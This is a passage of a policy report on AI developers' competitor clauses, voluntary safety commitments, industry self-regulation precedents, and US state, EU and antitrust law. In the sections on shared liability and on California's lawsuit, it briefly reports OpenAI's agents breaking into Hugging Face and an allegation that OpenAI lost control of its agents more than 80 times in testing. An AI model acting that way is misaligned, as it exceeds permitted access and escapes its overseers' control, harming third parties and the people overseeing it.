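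The second principle uses an if-then design and, as stated, has no exception for careless rivals. But OpenAI presented it as a starting point for shared standards, so it binds nobody until others agree to it. Downes dismissed the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as people become more capable and more confident in safety measures. Downes would be right if OpenAI could raise the limits whenever it felt confident, but limits that rose only when the evidence improved would still be a real constraint if someone other than the developer judged that evidence.

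Altman and Brockman also defended competition, writing that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". This complicates any plan for companies to slow down together, because an agreement strong enough to stop a race could also protect the current leaders.

OpenAI had already delayed training by September, so Anthropic should not be credited with starting its slowdown. Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's first essay that month. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing didn't mean stopping. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. The two leading companies were therefore moving in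 the same direction before the November announcement, each after incidents involving its own models.

Google did not visibly slow its releases, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had backed Amodei's September call for slower progress. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that the model, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth in seven weeks. This pace doesn't prove carelessness, since four frequent updates can involve less new danger than one large jump, and Google may have protected all of them well.

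It also wasn't a response to Anthropic's latest delays, since all four models came out before the delays were announced. By early December, only a few days had passed since the announcement, too few to tell whether any rival would slow its training to match Anthropic or use the delays to catch up.

### Was it enough?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but calculated that some of the measures would do very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how far each would push back dangerous capabilities:

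- **Six-week pretraining delay:** a median of only 2 to 3 days.
- **14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up:** about 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.
- **60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants legislators to consider:** about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and presumably start a better training run in January. The waiting period restricts the research itself and applies again with each new model, so its effects can accumulate. Lifland's estimates are the medians of wide distributions, and he thinks his pretraining estimate is slightly too low.

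But Anthropic's stated purpose was to gain time for work on security and alignment, and it moved people to that work. If they make the next model much harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Lifland estimates only the delay in capabilities, so he doesn't deny this. Amodei himself called the 14-day waiting period a small first step.

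Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the measures, the "race to the top" that Anthropic had hoped to start with its first policy. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this draws others into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

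Amodei offers some evidence that the good race works. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is an informal version of the matching clause, with the pressure coming from recruitment. However, it's his own account of his company's influence, and recruitment pressure works best for practices that attract staff without requiring much sacrifice. He accepts that being in front speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't the leader. Mowshowitz focuses on this point because it weakens the case for staying in the lead.

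Lifland's deeper disagreement is that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

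Even one of Anthropic's sharper critics would let a rival's conduct end a pause. But his default is restraint, which he would give up only after a serious attempt at agreement, whereas Appendix A permits proceeding by default.

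## Do voluntary safety commitments last without a regulator?

Voluntary safety commitments have worked in at least one dangerous industry, nuclear power, where outsiders inspected each company and careless companies lost money. AI developers face much less outside inspection and much less financial pressure to be careful. They have kept many of the promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024, but their record is worst on security and on letting outsiders check their work.

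### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and label AI-generated pictures and sound. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each one.

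The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Some points took very little effort to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. All 16 also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.

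Cost only partly explains which commitments companies kept. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap for a large company, yet half of the companies scored zero on that commitment. Labelling AI-generated images and audio takes engineering work, yet the eight companies that make image or audio models averaged 84% on that commitment. Six of those eight help run the coalition behind a shared labelling standard, which probably made the commitment easier to keep.

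The study's main weakness is that it measures disclosure. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, even though secrecy about security can be sensible. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since they might have done the same things anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes this commitment and reports that eight of the twenty signatories never published the framework they had promised.

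The Seoul promise has no exception for careless rivals, though companies can include one in the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic now says it can't commit to its own safety recommendations unilaterally. That is hard to reconcile with the promise, unless the recommendations don't count as Anthropic's thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

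Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on independent checks. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the third-ranked framework, by the Emirati company G42. The larger problem is that the study grades only the text of the frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

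A company can break a promise or remove it before it starts to matter, and xAI seems to have done both. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had committed to share in its framework. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published that August.

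### The latest ratings

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its July 2026 index, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and one did better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

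These grades are expert opinions, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Companies also score better on some indicators if they agree or cooperate with the institute, for example by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence or answering the institute's survey. The institute can't verify most of what companies report about themselves.

The index gives some idea of how much dropping a pledge hurts a company's reputation. It recommends that Anthropic reverse its February change to its pause commitment. Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same, and its safety framework got the highest mark of any company's. The reviewers may have thought that the new policy's additions partly made up for the change. Even so, these grades would do little to deter a rival from making a similar one.

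The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 to seek defence work. The promises that companies kept often required little sacrifice, but not always. Anthropic kept some limits on military use, and lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

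### Responsible Care

All three assessments rely mainly on what companies write and disclose. Researchers have been able to test self-regulation more directly in the chemical industry, because American law made factories report their toxic emissions.

The chemical industry's main US trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't say how far emissions had to fall. Companies assessed their own progress each year, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. In one publication, the association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them".

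In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved significantly more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its progress sped up after 1990, although the members' progress did not.

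The study covers emissions, not accidents, and its models explain only a little of the variation between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier. The study is still a warning about the AI scorecards, because anyone grading chemical companies by their published codes in 1995 would have put the members well ahead.

Criticism may have helped improve Responsible Care. In 2002, the industry answered the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in that improvement.

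### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, although no law required them to.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of about 20 people to each site roughly every two years, many of them on loan from other utilities. It grades the plant from 1 to 5, and its president reveals all the grades to the utilities' CEOs in a closed meeting, where the head of a badly graded plant has to explain the grade on the spot. The grade also affects the plant's insurance premiums. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut down plants, or delay starting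 them, until they had fixed specific safety problems.

The most famous case was Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO complained repeatedly in the 1980s about problems including staff sleeping on the job. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered the plant to close. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

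By 2010, the industry's rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s, and emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer. This is weaker evidence than King and Lenox had, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout.

Observers disagree about why INPO worked. King and Lenox draw on Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear commentator Devanney has a low opinion of the NRC and credits shared liability. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the plants in effect insured each other, so an accident at one would cost them all. If Devanney is right, an industry could police itself without a strong regulator, but it would still need a law that made companies pay for each other's accidents.

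### How AI compares

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear peer review | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from other CEOs, higher insurance costs, sometimes a shutdown | No industry body that penalises members |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Visiting teams about every two years | Some outside reviews, mostly at the developer's invitation |
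| Shared liability | Shared reputation only | Plants in effect insured each other | Shared reputation only |
| Regulator in the background | Did not enforce the codes | Could close a plant | Governments can restrict models, but rarely enforce the frameworks |
| Competition between members | Normal | Limited by regulation | Intense |

AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care than like INPO. They have one advantage over both because very few companies are at the frontier, while INPO had to bring together more than 20 utilities and Responsible Care had about 160 members.

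**Inspection** is the condition developers could most easily meet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes several ways to do it. A reviewer could grade a company against its published commitments, but many of these are too vague to give a clear result. The company could instead turn each commitment into specific controls, as firms already do for financial audits. For a competitor clause, one control might be a dated file on each rival, containing the evidence about its safeguards and the name of the executive who judged that evidence sufficient. A reviewer could check the file even if it were never made public.

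**Shared liability** is much further away. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wanted every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, much as the utilities felt after Three Mile Island. But AI developers don't insure each other, and one that suffers an accident may lose customers to its rivals. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The utilities had less to gain from doing that because regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless one.

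The US government has begun to act somewhat like a regulator. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted those restrictions on 30 June and also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can therefore stop a model quickly. But it stopped Fable 5 on national security grounds, not because Anthropic had broken its safety framework. The order therefore gave developers little reason to keep their own safety commitments.

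### Who holds developers to their promises now?

Without these conditions, developers answer mainly to their staff, customers, investors, the press and outside evaluators. There is little direct evidence of how much any of these groups influences what they do.

Of the groups that could hold a developer to its commitments, employees know the most about whether it keeps them. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for letting staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and for promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta, by contrast, was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Customers often want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did and as others do when they complain that a classifier has blocked a harmless request. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for delaying a model in November, but that doesn't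 mean they would punish a company for breaking a promise.

Outside evaluators depend on companies' cooperation. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey. Five companies also answered the next survey, but xAI, which was not required to respond, did not.

A competitor clause makes it harder for all of these groups to tell whether a company has kept its commitment. If a company has promised unconditionally to stop at some threshold, a journalist only needs to find out whether it crossed the threshold and whether it stopped. If the promise depends on rivals, the journalist also has to know how capable the rivals are and how good their safeguards are. An employee who believes Anthropic should have delayed a model can report a breach only if the duty to delay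 applied, and few employees will know enough about other companies to tell whether it did.

King and Lenox describe a similar problem in the chemical industry. A shared code could act as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, and after an accident a company could cite its membership as proof that it had not been negligent. A developer that used a competitor clause could likewise say, truthfully, that it had followed its policy. How much this matters depends on the clause. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any use, which at least lets critics respond.

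These pressures may still work without a promise to enforce. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. Within months, both had delayed training without any such agreement. They did so for reasons other than their written commitments, and those reasons may not lead them to delay again.

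### Does an honest exit make a promise last?

The best argument for a competitor clause is that it lets a company make an exception and keep the rest of its promise when keeping all of it becomes too difficult. Without the clause, the company would scrap the whole promise.

Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that a careless rival makes holding back too great a disadvantage. A company with an absolute promise drops it for good the first time this happens, so over five years it keeps the promise for 1.9 years on average (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵). A company with an exception suspends its promise only in the bad years, so it keeps it for 3.5 years on average. But using an exception is easier than publicly abandoning a promise. If the company finds a reason to use it in 60% of years, the average falls to 2 years and the advantage almost disappears. The advantage also disappears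 if the rival stays careless, because the company then never returns to its promise.

The few real cases are inconclusive. The bans on military use eroded, and so, arguably, has the Seoul promise, which had no exception for rivals. But Anthropic's old pledge did include a way to back out openly, and the company rewrote the pledge before ever using that option.

Judging by INPO, the burden of leaving a voluntary scheme seems to matter more than whether members can leave. Membership was voluntary, but a utility that left would have had to show the industry's insurer how it would get equally good oversight, and it risked losing its coverage. By 2011, none had left. A competitor clause could work similarly if a developer had to satisfy an outside inspector that its rival was careless, and if the permission expired after a few months unless the inspector renewed it. OpenAI's duty to make an announcement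 is a small burden of this kind. Anthropic's old footnote imposed a larger one, a duty to lobby for regulation.

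## How do existing and proposed laws affect these clauses?

California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will do the same from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. None of the three states forbids competitor clauses or sets how strict a framework must be. A developer that lowers its safeguards under such a clause therefore acts lawfully if it meets the clause's conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their clauses in voluntary policies, separate from the documents they publish to comply with the law, so these laws may not cover the clauses.

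### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers" (California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks from models it uses only internally.

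The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of this wording. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model as emerging.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
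|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When does that duty start? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who can sue for a penalty? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
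| Notice of material changes | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. New York originally set its maximums ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, but cut them in an amendment that also brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

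New York and Illinois go further than California on supervision. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for instance, make developers report each time they rely on a rival's conduct. In Illinois, auditors with no financial interest in the developer will see unredacted documents and describe any material deviations from the law's requirements. They could check whether a developer had evidence of a rival's carelessness before lowering a safeguard.

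A model trained with less computation than the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under any of the three laws, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year and recommend changes, starting by January 2027.

### Does a rival's model count?

All three laws rule out one version of the marginal-risk argument, that a model adds little risk if other models already provide the same information. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do so by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than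 a foundation model", meaning the broadly trained, general-purpose models behind chatbots.

A model's dangerous instructions don't count towards catastrophic risk if a textbook contains the same instructions, but they do count if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Anthropic made the same distinction in version 1.0 of its policy and abandoned it a year later.

This affects which risks a framework must address, but not how far a developer must reduce them. A developer could acknowledge that its model poses a catastrophic risk, observe that a rival's model poses the same risk, and go ahead.

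The definition may matter more for public statements. The three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that called its risk negligible only because a rival's chatbot is equally dangerous would rely on a comparison the legal definition excludes. It could still defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### A worked case

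Suppose a developer's legally required framework commits it to blocking 95% of dangerous biology requests, and the developer starts blocking only 80%. A competitor clause in the same document allows this if the developer has confirmed that a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and the developer tells the public.

A developer that has met all three conditions has followed its framework. It hasn't changed the framework's text either, so it doesn't have to give the 30-day notice. It has to make a prompt announcement only because the clause requires one, and without that condition it wouldn't have to. Some information may come out later, because when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. But loosening a filter around an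 unchanged model might not count as a substantial modification, and the developer's framework sets out how it decides that.

A developer that never properly confirmed its rival's conduct has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Publicly claiming to have confirmed the conduct could be a separate violation. Good faith can excuse the false claim but not the failure to follow the framework.

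Without a competitor clause, going down to 80% would be a breach unless the developer amended the framework. It could do so without anyone's permission, but would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification, so the developer could cite a rival's carelessness. It is less clear whether the developer could rely on the new version before publishing it. The 30-day period seems to allow this, but the developer's duty is to follow a framework that it publishes.

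A company with a competitor clause can therefore lower its safeguards with less publicity than one that has to amend its rules. Legislators could close this gap by treating every use of such a clause as a material modification.

Who bears the burden of proof under the clause would also matter in court. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm the rival's conduct, so if the clause were part of a legally binding framework, the state would only have to show that OpenAI hadn't done so. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, the state would first have to show that Anthropic had the evidence about its rivals that triggers a duty to delay. If that evidence were in doubt, Anthropic could proceed under its policy and would also be protected from a lawsuit.

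### When the clause is in a voluntary document

Both clauses are in voluntary policies, not in the documents their companies have designated for legal purposes. In California, OpenAI relies on its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

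If the courts accept this division, breaking the voluntary policy doesn't in itself violate SB 53. Anthropic could ignore a duty to delay under Appendix A without breaching the law, as long as it followed its compliance framework. It could also rewrite Appendix A without giving the state's 30-day notice. OpenAI could use its loosening clause without meeting all the conditions, but it would still have to keep the remaining risk acceptable under its governance framework.

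However, the law may not allow this division. California defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies fit that description. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't exempt a document from the law by calling it something else. OpenAI's statement that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices would support that argument. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has published one. No court appears to have decided the question.

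The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers what a developer tells the public, in any document, about managing catastrophic risk. Breaking an old promise doesn't make it false, but a company would have a weaker defence if it left the promise on its website while knowingly ignoring it.

A company that risks a fine for every broken promise has a reason to promise very little. Keeping a separate, voluntary policy lets it set harder goals, but the law then enforces the promises companies were most confident of keeping, while those that might require a delay stay voluntary.

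### The first disputes

Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The case looked like a possible first test of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". They disagreed partly over unclear wording, and the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. OpenAI published its separate governance framework three months later, so an accusation based only on the Preparedness Framework might now be harder to bring under SB 53.

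California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes at OpenAI, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

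The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. If the state wins its claim about misleading statements, a developer's voluntary promises could carry legal weight whichever document they are in. A rival's carelessness would be a poor defence, because the issue would be what OpenAI had told people about its own safeguards.

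### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter details these duties. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 and xAI signed only that chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

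Under the Code, a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, usually by defining tiers of capability. It must allow a safety margin, and it may not simply proceed if the risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's governance framework follows this pattern and includes a written justification for why the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. That wording suggests an absolute standard of risk. The Code has no general exception for a company whose rivals are equally dangerous.

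Rivals can still affect a company's judgment of acceptable risk, because the Code lets companies propose what level is acceptable and expects them to study the market, including other companies' models. But a company that has signed the Code must send its framework and its reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office. If it relied on a rival's carelessness to justify a risk, officials could notice and object before the public knew.

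The Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models resembles a competitor clause but has a different effect. It lets a company skip some work, chiefly independent external evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model's risks must be acceptable, which the Code's full assessment normally establishes. The company must also know a great deal about that model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.

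Google could therefore compare a new Gemini model with an older one that it has fully assessed. It would seldom know enough about an OpenAI model to use it as the reference, and a careless rival's model shouldn't qualify. The rule saves companies from repeating tests but doesn't allow them to accept more risk.

The Code makes one concession to what other developers have done. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as Google DeepMind's: thieves gain little from stealing what they can get elsewhere. But the Code's exemption is narrower, because the other model must be more capable and its weights must be public, whereas under Google's framework a comparable public model with weaker security can be enough.

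Suppose a developer would lose $100 million by holding a model back. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the developer's decision wouldn't change even if it were sure to be fined. The maximum European fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and a one-in-six chance of paying it would equal the cost of holding back. European fines can therefore change a developer's incentives in a race, while California's fines alone can't do much, although a lawsuit may also damage a company's reputation.

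### Proposals to bind all developers

Developers say they need competitor clauses because a careful company might stop while others continue. If the same rule bound all developers, they would have less need for these clauses.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, doesn't go that far. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, and the audits are to be both internal and external (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is only "morally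 binding", though it leaves room for later legislation (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

The external audits could still help Anthropic, which needs strong evidence about its rivals before Appendix A can oblige it to match them. But they would help only if the auditors examined the right things and other companies could learn the results.

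Amodei wants legislation. His November essay proposes five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Every covered company would have to wait, so none would fall behind another by complying. Embedded evaluators could tell a regulator how close each company was to a dangerous threshold without telling its rivals, so restraint would no longer depend on what Anthropic could find out about OpenAI.

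But the speed limit alone would let a company continue on day 91 even if it still couldn't show that its model was safe. To replace the duty in Appendix A, a law would also need to specify what a company must demonstrate and give the government power to stop it. Amodei's proposals include a power to block risky training, but its effect would depend largely on when officials could use it.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, was weak on that point. As Stanciuc reported, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government therefore couldn't have acted in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't yet convince others that it's dangerous. Developers there would still have relied on their own policies, including the competitor clauses.

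The draft would also have overridden some state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a badly worded federal act could have removed the duty to follow a published framework and put little in its place. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

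One of OpenAI's proposals would replace competitor clauses more directly if Congress adopted it. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold, with no exception for careless rivals. But Altman and Brockman haven't settled who would judge those safeguards, and OpenAI's present framework is also weakest on that point.

Anthropic is preparing its own policy framework on the pace of development. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to publish it by 15 January 2027 and will explain its decision if it doesn't. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the pace framework contains promises about Anthropic's own speed, the company will again have to decide whether to make them conditional on what its rivals do.

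### Objections to these proposals

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion, since the head of a leading AI company is proposing rules for its competitors. Audits and evaluators cost small companies proportionally more, and a shared limit on the speed of AI development could help the leading company stay ahead.

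But the strength of Sacks's objection depends on the details. The state laws already exempt companies with revenues of $500 million or less from their main duties. The effect of the waiting period depends mostly on which model regulators use as the baseline for "much stronger". If they compare a new model with the best model anyone has, the wait falls mostly on the leader and gives others time to catch up. If they compare it with the company's own previous model, a company making a large jump from behind would also have to wait, and Sacks's objection would be stronger.

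Foreign developers are harder to cover. New York's law covers large developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state, and Europe's Act covers models offered in the EU. A foreign company that builds a model at home and doesn't offer it in those places can fall outside both laws. A developer worried about such a company still has the original reason for a competitor clause. Congress might even write such a clause into law, for example by suspending the wait if a Chinese company came close to the frontier.

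Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes to deal with foreign competition by negotiating with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. His view is plausible for a delay of two or three months, but it doesn't justify a delay of several years. Lifland estimated that making the risk very small would take far longer than the lead would last.

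### May rivals agree to delay together?

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to wait as a substitute for a law that binds everyone. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. They could see a joint promise to release no new models for six months as such an agreement.

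Good intentions are not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended rules that prevented members from competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe, and held that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI developers who agreed with each other to slow down because racing is dangerous would be relying on a similar argument.

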